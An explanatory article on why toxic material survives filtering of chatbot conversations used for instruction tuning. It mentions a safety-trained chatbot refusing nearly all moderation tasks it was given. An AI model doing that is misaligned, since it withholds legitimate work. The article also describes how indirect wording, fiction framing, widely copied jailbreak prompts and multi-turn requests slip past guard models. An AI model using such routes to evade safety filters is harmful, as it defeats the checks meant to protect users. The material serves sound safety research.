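# Toxic content left in instruction-tuning data after filtering, and why safety training is still needed

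## How user conversations become training data

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow instructions using pairs of requests and replies. Many of these pairs come from people's conversations with an earlier chatbot, which can include insults, sexual stories and questions about hurting somebody. Developers try to filter out this material before training with lists of forbidden words and classifiers (models that score a text for toxicity), but some of it remains. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story requests in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations called WildChat, found that erotic, explicit and toxic content was still prevalent there, even though WildChat's makers had labelled toxic prompts and redacted data when users asked. This matters because a model learns to imitate the replies in its training conversations. Even a perfect filter would not show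 a model how to answer a harmful request, so developers still need separate safety training.

### The stages of training

Chatbot training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on a dataset of requests and replies, making those replies more probable. Instruction tuning usually takes this form. Preference training comes last and uses comparisons or scores of whole replies to teach the model which replies are better.

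The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo models, so readers can see how much of it comes from user conversations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The SFT dataset for the Instruct version, which is meant for everyday chat, has 2,152,112 prompts. WildChat supplied 302,406 of them, about one in seven, and 30,248 of the 259,922 prompts for preference training. The team also mixed instruction data into a late phase of base-model training, so the stages overlap.

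Real user conversations are hard to replace with other training data. While choosing their data mix, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an older Olmo model on a base set of 100,000 examples and then added one kind of data at a time. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares chat replies, from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the seven other additions, including mathematics, code and science, raised it above 6.8. A developer who discarded user conversations because some are toxic would lose much of this improvement.

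### What a model learns from a conversation

Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional loss for instruction tuning, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log p\left(r_{i,j}\mid x_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}
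$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the request in example $i$, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the reply, and $n_i$ is the length of the reply. The model assigns each reply token a probability, given the request and the reply so far. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. The loss falls towards zero as these probabilities approach 1.

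The request appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the model learns what to say after it but is not trained to write it. Most instruction tuning has followed this convention. For example, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of an early open chatbot, describes computing the loss only on the chatbot's output.

Some developers train models on prompts as well as replies. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave prompt tokens a default weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for reply tokens, until it dropped the setting in January 2024. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a range of weights on five models and three datasets. The conventional choice of ignoring prompt tokens never gave the best average performance, and the best weights gave a relative improvement of about 6.55%. Their benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning and chat quality, not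 safety. A developer who gave weight to prompts in user conversations would be training the model slightly to write what users write, including abuse.

Every reply token counts equally in the training loss, so a harmful answer of 600 tokens contributes thirty times as many terms as a refusal of 20 tokens. A count of harmful examples can therefore understate their share of the training signal.

Since the loss falls on the reply, a toxic request does not make an example bad. It helps to cross the two parts of a conversation:

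| | Good reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | A user asks how to clean a bathroom and gets sound advice. This is ordinary useful data. | The same user gets advice to mix products that give off poisonous gas. The model learns to do harm that nobody asked for. |
| **Harmful request** | A user, swearing, demands help frightening a former partner. The reply declines and addresses the anger. The model learns how to handle such a request. | The reply drafts the threats. The model learns to comply. |

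A filter that checks only the request would delete both examples in the bottom row, including one worth keeping, and would keep the dangerous bathroom advice. Polite language makes filtering even harder. If the user had asked for the threats politely and received a polite draft, the example would still belong in the bottom right cell, even though it contained no rude words.

Whether a harmful request gets a harmful reply depends heavily on the chatbot, so logs from a permissive chatbot carry many more harmful replies into training than logs from a cautious one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool over one million conversations with 25 models. For Vicuna-13B, which had no safety-specific training, the tool flagged a user message in 15,925 conversations and a model reply in 13,463. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse, the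 counts were 831 and 53. The users and their requests differed between the models, and the tool makes mistakes, but the gap is too wide for these to explain all of it.

A developer can also keep the request and replace the reply. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1. This may move an example from the right-hand column to the left, but only if the newer model handles the request well.

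### Where the conversations come from

Four public collections recur in this field, and they differ most in what the users agreed to.

Users gave the most explicit consent for WildChat, whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their transcripts collected and shared. The first release, in 2024, held one million conversations, and a later version holds 3,199,860, according to *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

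LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Zheng and colleagues collected the conversations between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Visitors did not register, and they consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations with personal information and attached the moderation tool's output to every message. They left unsafe conversations in so that researchers could study them, so anyone who trains on the raw dataset has to do the filtering.

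ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these to train Vicuna and filtered out some "inappropriate or low-quality samples", but did not give its criteria. The people who posted the conversations had chosen to share them with others, but had not necessarily agreed to their use in training.

ShareChat also relies on users choosing to share their conversations. Yan and colleagues searched web archives for the public links that chatbot services create when a user presses "share", and recovered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. They removed personal details automatically and released the data for non-commercial research. *sharetrawl*, a weekly updated extension, had reached 244,484 conversations from nine services by September 2026. Its access terms require anyone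 training a model on the data to filter it themselves first.

Some of these projects let people withdraw their conversations. The current version of WildChat leaves out users who asked for removal, and *sharetrawl* deletes withdrawn conversations from its earlier versions as well. Removal does not change models already trained on an older copy.

How a collection was gathered also affects how toxic it is. Zheng and colleagues think most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out models, and testing a model's limits is part of that hobby. People who share links to their conversations choose ones they are willing to show. Yan and colleagues see this self-selection in their data, where the moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. None of the collections is a representative sample of what people say to chatbots in private.

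The companies that run the large chatbots hold far more conversations than any of these datasets contains. Yan and colleagues write that commercial systems typically undergo continuous fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on conversation logs and human feedback. Zheng and colleagues note that the companies often keep these logs private for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how much toxic material the logs contain or how much survives filtering. Most public evidence on this comes from the open datasets, and it may not apply to the companies' logs.

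### Two meanings of "toxic"

Studies use "toxic" in two partly overlapping senses. The older sense is offensive language. Detoxify, a widely used classifier that Yan and colleagues applied to ShareChat, was trained on labelled internet comments and scores text for general toxicity (rude or disrespectful remarks), severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. Sexually explicit text usually counts as toxic in this sense too, though its boundaries are unclear. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* describes story requests that fall between body humour and eroticism and are hard to label either way.

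The second sense is help with causing harm, such as instructions for making a weapon or carrying out a fraud, which may be politely worded. Dialogue for a foul-mouthed villain in a novel is offensive in the first sense but doesn't help anyone cause harm.

Labelling schemes often mix depictions of harm with requests for dangerous help. Zheng and colleagues gave their moderation models five categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and harassment. They defined violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Yet in their worked example, they labelled a question about making a bomb as violence, although it depicts none of these things. The scheme had no category for dangerous help, so the example went into the nearest one.

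The amount of toxic content found depends on how "toxic" is defined. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* ran two classifiers over the same 1,985,426 messages. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of them, while Llama Guard, which looks for a broader range of unsafe content, flagged 4.80%. The classifiers also used different thresholds, so the gap does not come from their definitions alone. A third set of labels in the same dataset covers a still wider range of harms. It flags 14,998 conversations, and 12,564 of these contain misinformation, most of which few people would call toxic.

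### Prevalence, precision and recall

Prevalence is the share of texts in a dataset that are toxic. Recall is the share of those toxic texts that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the texts it flags that are actually toxic.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 conversations and 500 are toxic, a prevalence of 5%. A filter flags 600 conversations, of which 400 are toxic and 200 harmless. Its recall is 400/500, or 80%, and its precision is 400/600, or 67%. After the developer deletes everything flagged, 9,400 conversations remain and 100 of them are toxic. This residual toxic content makes up 1.06% of the new dataset. In general, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and precision $P$, the toxic share after filtering is

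$$
\frac{\pi\,(1-R)}{1-\pi R/P}
$$

When toxic texts are rare, the denominator stays close to 1, so how much toxic text remains after filtering depends almost entirely on recall. Precision determines how many harmless conversations the filter also removes, here 200.

Precision also depends on how much of the dataset is toxic. If only 50 of the 10,000 conversations were toxic and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would catch 40 of them and flag about 209 harmless ones, for a precision of 16%. Precision measured on a test set that is half toxic is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary chat logs.

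The share of texts that a filter flags can differ from the share that is toxic. In the example, the 100 misses and 200 false alarms partly cancel out, so the filter flags 6% of texts when 5% are toxic. Zheng and colleagues report that their tool flagged about 5% of conversations, but warn that the real figure is probably higher because the tool may have low recall. They count a conversation as unsafe if the tool flags any message in it, so a long conversation has more chances to qualify, and a rate per conversation is not comparable with a rate per message.

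## How keyword and classifier filters decide what to remove

A filter scores each text, then applies a rule to the score to keep or drop the text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes data selection in general this way, calling the scoring step a "utility function" and the rule, which is often a threshold, a "selection mechanism". A keyword filter scores a text 1 for a match and 0 for no match. Toxicity classifiers and model judges produce finer scores, so the developer has to choose the threshold.

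### Keyword filters

A keyword filter first normalizes the text: it converts capitals to lower case, strips punctuation and may replace digits that stand in for letters, so that "S3X!" becomes "sex". It then searches for every entry on its list and removes the text if it finds one. Some filters match parts of words, so "sex" also matches "Sussex". The procedure takes little enough compute to run on billions of pages, and anyone can check which word caused a removal.

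A well-known example comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for pretraining. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, the dataset's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The list was created to keep words such as "sex" and "porn" out of a search engine's autocompletions, but a word unsuitable as a search suggestion can be ordinary on a web page or in a conversation. Filtering with this list would delete "Is it safe to have sex after a hernia operation?" Because the list includes "ass", it would also delete "It was a cold-ass morning", a harmless remark that uses a construction common in African-American English.

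In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied two lists to web text that mentioned named people: the C4 list and one based on the hate-speech database HateBase. The C4 list's most frequent matches were mostly about pornography. The HateBase list's top five included "married to", "of white" and "dykes". That list would flag "She was married to a baker" and "The Dutch built dykes to keep out the sea", as well as sentences in which lesbians call themselves dykes.

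Keyword filters also keep harmful text that contains no listed word. "How can I get my grandmother to sign over her house without her understanding the papers?" is a request for help with fraud, but every word is ordinary. A longer list does not solve the problem, because adding "grandmother" or "sign" would delete thousands of harmless conversations.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier converts the text into a list of numbers, $h$, that represents its content. For each category $c$, such as insults or threats, it then computes a score between 0 and 1. In Detoxify the last step has this form:

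$$
s_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}}
$$

Training sets the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$. A text for which the sum in the exponent, $w_c\cdot h+b_c$, is 0.4 gets a score of 0.60, and a text for which it is −1.5 gets a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would remove the first text and keep the second.

Detoxify returns six scores, but the maintainers of *sharetrawl* use only the one for general toxicity and flag a message at 0.5 or above. Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. OpenAI's Moderation service covers a wider range, including self-harm and violence. It returns both scores and a yes-or-no result, so developers can set their own thresholds or use OpenAI's.

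Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The score does not measure how harmful the text is, so a mild insult that everyone would call rude can score higher than a veiled threat.

Classifiers can recognize insults that aren't on any keyword list, but they also learn accidental patterns in their training data. Many abusive comments mention minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Welbl and colleagues give "gay" as an example of a term that causes false alarms.

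Most of these tools were built for short comments and handle long texts poorly. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) ran Perspective on whole web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces, taking the highest score of any piece and setting the threshold at 0.4. Taking the highest score prevents a long harmless passage from diluting the score of a short toxic one, but splitting the page separates each piece from its context.

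Developers often run quality classifiers too, which keep text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. These classifiers are poor substitutes for toxicity filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15% of all sentences but kept about 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged.

### Guard models and model judges

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a conversation is safe. A typical one takes a request and a reply, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a category of harm. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. Because these models are trained on dangerous requests as well as abuse, they can flag polite requests for help with fraud.

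WildGuard, a guard model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), checks separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A developer can use these results to delete harmful replies while keeping good refusals. Two guard models released in 2025 are more flexible. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer writes.

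A model judge is a general language model that applies written criteria without special training for the task. Mendu and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-4 Omni that cover five kinds of harm. For each kind, the judge must separate "topical" text, which discusses the harm neutrally, from "toxic" text, which promotes it or helps with it. A medical article about preventing suicide would be topical and stay in the dataset, although a keyword filter might delete it for containing "self-harm".

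Even with written criteria, the judge had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. The instructions also worked much less well with other models. One 32-billion-parameter model found only 3% of the toxic pages, compared with 79% for GPT-4 Omni. A developer who changes the judge therefore has to test the criteria again.

### Using a cheap model with an expensive one

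Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so many pipelines screen the data with a cheaper tool and send only suspicious texts to the large model. If the screen passes on a share $R_1$ of the toxic texts, and the judge flags a share $R_2$ of those, the combined recall is

$$
R = R_1R_2
$$

If a screen flags 95% of toxic texts and a judge confirms 90% of those, their combined recall is 85.5%. The judge can correct the screen's false alarms, but it never receives the toxic texts that the screen missed. It therefore makes sense to set the screen's threshold low, so that it flags more texts.

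The *sharetrawl* maintainers label conversations in two stages. A cheap model, GLM-5.3-Flash, passes on any conversation that it scores at 5 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then scores each of these from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as a flag. The first stage rejected 151,783 of 243,997 conversations (about 62%), so Opus did not have to score them. To check for misses, the maintainers ran Opus on 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. This is strong evidence that the first stage rejects little that Opus would have flagged, but the check cannot reveal harm that both models miss.

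A word list can also serve as the screen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining data, used a blocklist to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which of them to remove. This removed 4.96% of documents from the data for the last phase of pretraining. The researchers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazardous documents. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science in the data similar.

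Another way to save money is to have the expensive model label a sample and then train a small classifier on the labels. Mendu and colleagues trained one with 149 million parameters on about 253,000 web pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled. It was far cheaper to run, but it also made the judge's usual mistake with news reports.

In 2025, Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers used a small fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94.

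### Choices that change the result

The same conversation can survive one filter and fail another. Suppose a user complains that "my damn ex" has blocked him everywhere, and the chatbot sympathizes. He then asks politely how to find out which gym she uses and when she goes, without her noticing. The chatbot suggests ways to work it out from her friends' photos. The filters might give these results (the scores are invented):

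| | Complaint | Sympathetic reply | Request to track her | Advice on tracking her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyword filter** | match ("damn") | no match | no match | no match |
| **Toxicity classifier** | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Guard model** | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

A model judge that considered the whole conversation might score it 90 out of 100 and explain that the chatbot had helped with stalking.

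The keyword filter and the toxicity classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, would both remove this conversation, but because of the harmless complaint. If the user had left out "damn", both would probably have kept the advice on stalking. The guard model flags the right messages at a threshold of 0.5 but would flag nothing at 0.9, the threshold that *sharetrawl* uses for Llama Guard.

Small changes in the threshold can greatly increase how much data is removed. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 pages had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of the pages, 0.1 removed 43%, and 0.05 removed 78%. Thresholds are also not comparable across tools. Mendu and colleagues got the best results from one hate-speech classifier on their data with a threshold of 0.05, while Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8 for Perspective.

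Developers sometimes choose a filter's threshold for reasons other than safety, such as dataset size. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining dataset, compared a strict threshold that removed even slightly toxic text with a looser one meant to keep enough data.

The unit of decision matters as much as the threshold. If the developer filters single messages, the keyword filter would delete the complaint about the ex and leave the stalking advice in the dataset. Judging whole conversations avoids this, but makes false alarms more common in long ones. If a tool wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of $n$ messages is

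$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

If a filter judges each message separately with a 1% error rate, and the errors are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of making at least one error in a ten-message conversation. A tool can also judge the conversation as one text, which lets it use the context. The *sharetrawl* judge reads conversations in stretches of up to 40,000 characters and keeps the most severe verdict. It flagged 6.15% of conversations, while a similar two-stage procedure flagged 2.98% of single messages.

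What a filter removes also depends on whether it checks the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. A filter that checks only user messages deletes good refusals along with the requests they answer. Checking only replies can miss harmful exchanges, because a short answer such as "Yes, that would work" may look harmless without the question.

Developers who run several tools must also decide whether one flag is enough. Removing a text when any tool flags it catches more toxic material but also more harmless material, while requiring all the tools to agree catches less of both. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, two classifiers flagged about 3,900 sentences between them but agreed on only about 950. In the stalking example, all three tools flag something at a threshold of 0.5, so a filter that requires agreement would remove the conversation. But the tools never all flag the same message,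 so the same filter applied to individual messages would remove nothing.

### What open pipelines do with chat data

Published pipelines often do less toxicity filtering than their lists of filters might suggest. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier training recipe from Ai2, used 100,000 WildChat prompts for supervised fine-tuning, all from conversations with GPT-4. The team removed empty messages, prompts with certain keywords such as "OpenAI", and replies that mentioned a model or its developer. These steps were probably meant to stop the new model from presenting itself as another developer's, and none of them targets toxicity.

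The team's cleaned copy of WildChat has "safety_decontaminated" in its name because the team removed conversations that overlapped with the questions in its safety tests, so that the model could not score well by having seen those questions in training. This removed 5.4% of the data. The step did not filter for toxicity, so a harmful prompt that did not resemble a test question would have stayed.

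For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues filtered for safety by removing WildChat examples whose prompt or reply was tagged "unsafe" in the dataset's metadata, so they relied on the classifiers and thresholds that WildChat's makers had chosen. The filtering stage that included this step removed 14.57% of the WildChat prompts carried over from *Tulu 3* and 48.09% of a newer batch. The paper does not report what share of these removals was due to unsafe tags, so neither figure measures toxicity. The 48.09% removal rate is far above the roughly 6% of WildChat user messages that a moderation tool flagged in the ShareChat study, which suggests that other checks accounted for many of the removals.

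Old tags also don't cover newly generated replies. Ettinger and colleagues kept the WildChat prompts for their reasoning model but generated new replies with DeepSeek R1, so a tag on an original reply describes text that is no longer in the dataset. Their other filters removed replies with heavy repetition, mentions of other developers, or 5% or more Chinese characters, but none of these filters checks for harm.

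In the preference data for the reasoning model, the team applied its topic and model-identity filters only to the preferred reply in each pair. It did not filter the rejected replies, reasoning that a bad reply can provide a useful contrast.

These two projects are unusually open about their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filtering scripts and results. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for harmful content but gives little detail. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which thresholds the developer used or how much text each filtering decision covered.

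### What over-removal costs

Two studies from 2021 showed that removing toxic text can make a model worse at handling harmless text by or about minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments labelled as nontoxic, which is much like training it on filtered data. They also tested methods that steer the model away from toxic words as it generates text. They measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means the model predicts the text less well.

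Perplexity rose on all the tweets, but more on those in African-American English and those that mentioned minority identities. With one steering method, it grew by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions and 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English. When people compared the models' continuations of tweets, the detoxified models also strayed from the topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

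Xu and colleagues trace the removal of harmless text to the labels used to train filters. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake harmless remarks for abuse. Many truly toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A filter trained on such labels removes harmless text that uses this dialect or mentions these groups, which leaves the model fewer examples of it to learn from.

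Welbl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger model. They trained versions of it on C4 pages filtered with Perspective, and also tried filtering and steering the model's output. These methods reduced toxicity in both human and automatic ratings, but they also increased the model's loss, disproportionately on text by and about marginalized groups. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering can also weaken a model's ability to recognize toxicity.

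Stranisci and Hardmeier later compared how often different filters remove mentions of different groups of people. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in their sample and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The classifier profanity-check removed 0.89% and 0.21%, respectively. Perspective, with its threshold set at 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the mentions of every group, so the imbalance depends on the tool and the setting. Part of the imbalance also reflects what the filters are meant to remove, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The study counted only people with Wikipedia pages, so it does not show how filters affect text in dialect or ordinary people's writing about themselves.

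These experiments all used web pages, comments or tweets, and the effect may be larger or smaller in chatbot conversations. The mechanism would be the same, though. A filter that deletes medical questions or messages in dialect also deletes the helpful replies that instruction tuning depends on. Developers can look for this loss by reading a sample of what they removed. Anthropic's researchers did so for their weapons filter and found that the flagged samples contained the information they wanted to remove. For user conversations, the sample would need to include enough dialect, health questions and mentions of minority groups to show whether the filter treats them differently.

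## What the filters miss and how much remains

A filter that removes too much harmless text can still leave toxic text behind. Researchers need conversations that people have read and labelled to measure how much remains, because the filter doesn't flag the toxic text it misses.

### An early test on real prompts

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages from conversations with the Vicuna chatbot in March and April 2023. They counted a message as toxic if it contained undesired content, such as racism or sexual material, or was an attempt to trick the chatbot into producing such content. By this standard, 7.10% were toxic.

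The team ran existing tools on half of the dataset at their recommended settings. OpenAI's Moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective caught 2.7%. Their precision was high (84.3% and 90.9%), so their main fault was missing toxic messages. After training on the other half of the dataset, a small language model, RoBERTa-base, caught 68.7% of the toxic messages with a precision of 75.9%. When the team trained the same model on six older toxicity datasets combined, it caught only 37.2%, so much of the improvement came from training on real chatbot prompts.

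Another major reason for Perspective's poor result was its recommended threshold of 0.7, which was too high for chatbot prompts. To save work, Lin and colleagues had used Perspective to screen messages before labelling them, and treated any message that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this screen missed only one of 48 toxic messages, so the scores were informative. But the low threshold would catch too many harmless messages to work as a filter on its own. In the first batch of 7,599 messages, it left 2,931 for people to read, and most of those must have been harmless.

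OpenAI has since replaced its moderation model, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The test covers only opening messages, over 99% of them in English, and the scores exclude messages that the Perspective screen removed.

### Why toxic messages get through

Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media usually state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A classifier trained on comments learns to recognize insults, so it may not flag a request like "Could you help me write a friendly letter that makes my tenant think she has to leave by Friday?"

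Guard models handle polite requests better, but wording still affects them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that four guard models flagged harmful requests far less often when the wording only implied their purpose. The chatbot in the study was also much more likely to answer these indirect requests, and most of its answers were harmful. In training data, then, the requests most likely to get past a filter are also the most likely to come with a harmful reply.

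A request for fiction can also hide a real request for harmful instructions. If a user asks for a scene where a chemist teaches an apprentice to make a poison, the instructions may work outside the story. But a filter that removed every dark scene would delete a lot of ordinary fiction. Lin and colleagues separately labelled messages that used harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot, which made up 1.75% of the dataset. OpenAI's tool caught 10.5% of these, and RoBERTa trained on the older datasets caught 5.1%. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5%, a higher recall than it had on toxic messages as a whole.

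That success may depend on repetition. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *WildChat* that many prompts of this kind were exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in their collection. A classifier can easily learn the wording of a popular prompt, but a new prompt may get past it. The seven prompts also brought many toxic replies into the logs. Detoxify or OpenAI Moderation flagged between 16% and 71% of the chatbot's answers, depending on the prompt.

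Some harm becomes apparent only over several messages. Suppose a user mentions that his neighbours fly to Spain on Friday. Later he asks how long the police usually take to respond to a house alarm, and then which valuables are easiest to sell without a receipt. A filter that scores each message separately would probably pass all three. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model for both single prompts and long conversations, notes that manipulative intent can unfold gradually over a long text. ToxicChat contains only opening messages, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn (a user's message and the chatbot's reply).

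ToxicChat also cannot show how well filters work in other languages. Only 53% of turns in WildChat are in English, while 13% are in Chinese and 12% in Russian. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts in many languages. The model's F1 score ranged across languages from 0.74 to 0.92 in strict mode, which treats "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and from 0.41 to 0.75 in loose mode, which treats them as safe. *Exstill* (2026) compared guard models in English and five other languages. Llama Guard 4 trailed a model a third of its size by 0.13 to 0.15 in English and by more in the other languages.

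*AprielGuard* reports more encouraging results on English tests machine-translated into eight languages and regional varieties. The model did consistently well, apart from a slight drop in Japanese. But translated English prompts are unlikely to contain the slang and code words that native speakers use, so real conversations are probably harder.

Harmful professional advice may contain no offensive words. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 examples about finance, medicine and law. They give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assessed value to allow for risk, so the user wants help misleading people about the asset's value. Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI Moderation all had overall F1 scores below 0.01 on this test, for both requests and replies. The guard model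 WildGuard did far better but still missed 37.1% of the harmful replies.

The researchers designed the test to be difficult. They had GPT-4o write the harmful requests and told it to use technical terms instead of openly harmful words in the shorter ones. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which the researchers acknowledge is not always illegal. The near-zero scores show a serious weakness in the older tools, but they do not measure how often such advice appears in user conversations.

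### How much current guard models catch

Choi and colleagues also ran guard models on ToxicChat, including their own model, ExpGuard. The table gives each model's recall and the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged:

| Guard model | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 3** | 50.0% | 5.1% |
| **ShieldGemma** | 57.5% | 1.9% |
| **ExpGuard** | 88.1% | 7.1% |
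| **WildGuard** | 91.2% | 9.7% |

The best models catch far more than the tools of 2023 did, but they also flag many harmless prompts. When Choi and colleagues set the thresholds so that each model flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, WildGuard's recall fell to 53.6% and ExpGuard's to 54.4%. At 5%, recall was 80.4% and 81.5%. ExpGuard may have had an advantage because its training data included prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, some of which came from the same Vicuna website as ToxicChat.

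*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a guard model called ARBITER. One version caught 87.85% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts, but its precision was 56.48%, so more than two in five of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

Many recent papers give only the F1 score for ToxicChat. In *Exstill*, Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters scored 0.831, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.740 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.509. Models with the same F1 can have different recall, but the score does set a minimum. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and F1 score $F$:

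$$
F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R=\frac{FP}{2P-F}\;\ge\;\frac{F}{2-F}
$$

Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 71% of the toxic prompts, and Llama Guard 4 at least 34%. These minimums are the shares they would have caught with perfect precision.

Choosing a filter by its F1 score can leave more toxic material in the data. *RealGuard* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat and found a higher F1 score in loose mode (0.83) than in strict mode (0.69). But across six sets of requests, the largest of which was ToxicChat, loose mode caught 78.0% of the harmful requests and strict mode caught 94.9%. Choosing loose mode for its F1 score would therefore leave in about four times as many harmful requests. *AprielGuard* tested filters on 987 harmful prompts from another collection, Aya. Qwen3Guard caught 76% of them in loose mode and 94% in strict mode, while Llama Guard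 4 caught 44%.

Harmful replies seem to be harder to catch than harmful requests. On five sets of replies in *RealGuard*, Qwen3Guard's strict mode caught 83.0% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5%. None of the models in the comparison caught more than 86.3%. In instruction tuning, missed replies matter more than missed requests because the model learns mainly from the replies.

### What the tools flag in public collections

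Few collections have human labels, so most published toxicity rates are the shares that a tool flagged. OpenAI's tool flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of which contained sexual content, but it also missed many potentially harmful conversations.

Zheng and colleagues built a test from 110 toxic messages that version 005 of OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged and 25 harmless ones. The models had to assign each message to the right categories of harm. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.71, a version of Vicuna fine-tuned for moderation scored 0.65, and the next version of OpenAI's tool, 006, scored 0.36. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero because it refused nearly all the moderation tasks. Such refusals are a risk when a developer uses a safety-trained chatbot as a judge.

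The test shows that the update to OpenAI's tool fixed only some of its earlier misses and that other models could recognize many of them. It does not measure the tool's recall on the whole collection, because the selection made the test unusually hard for that tool.

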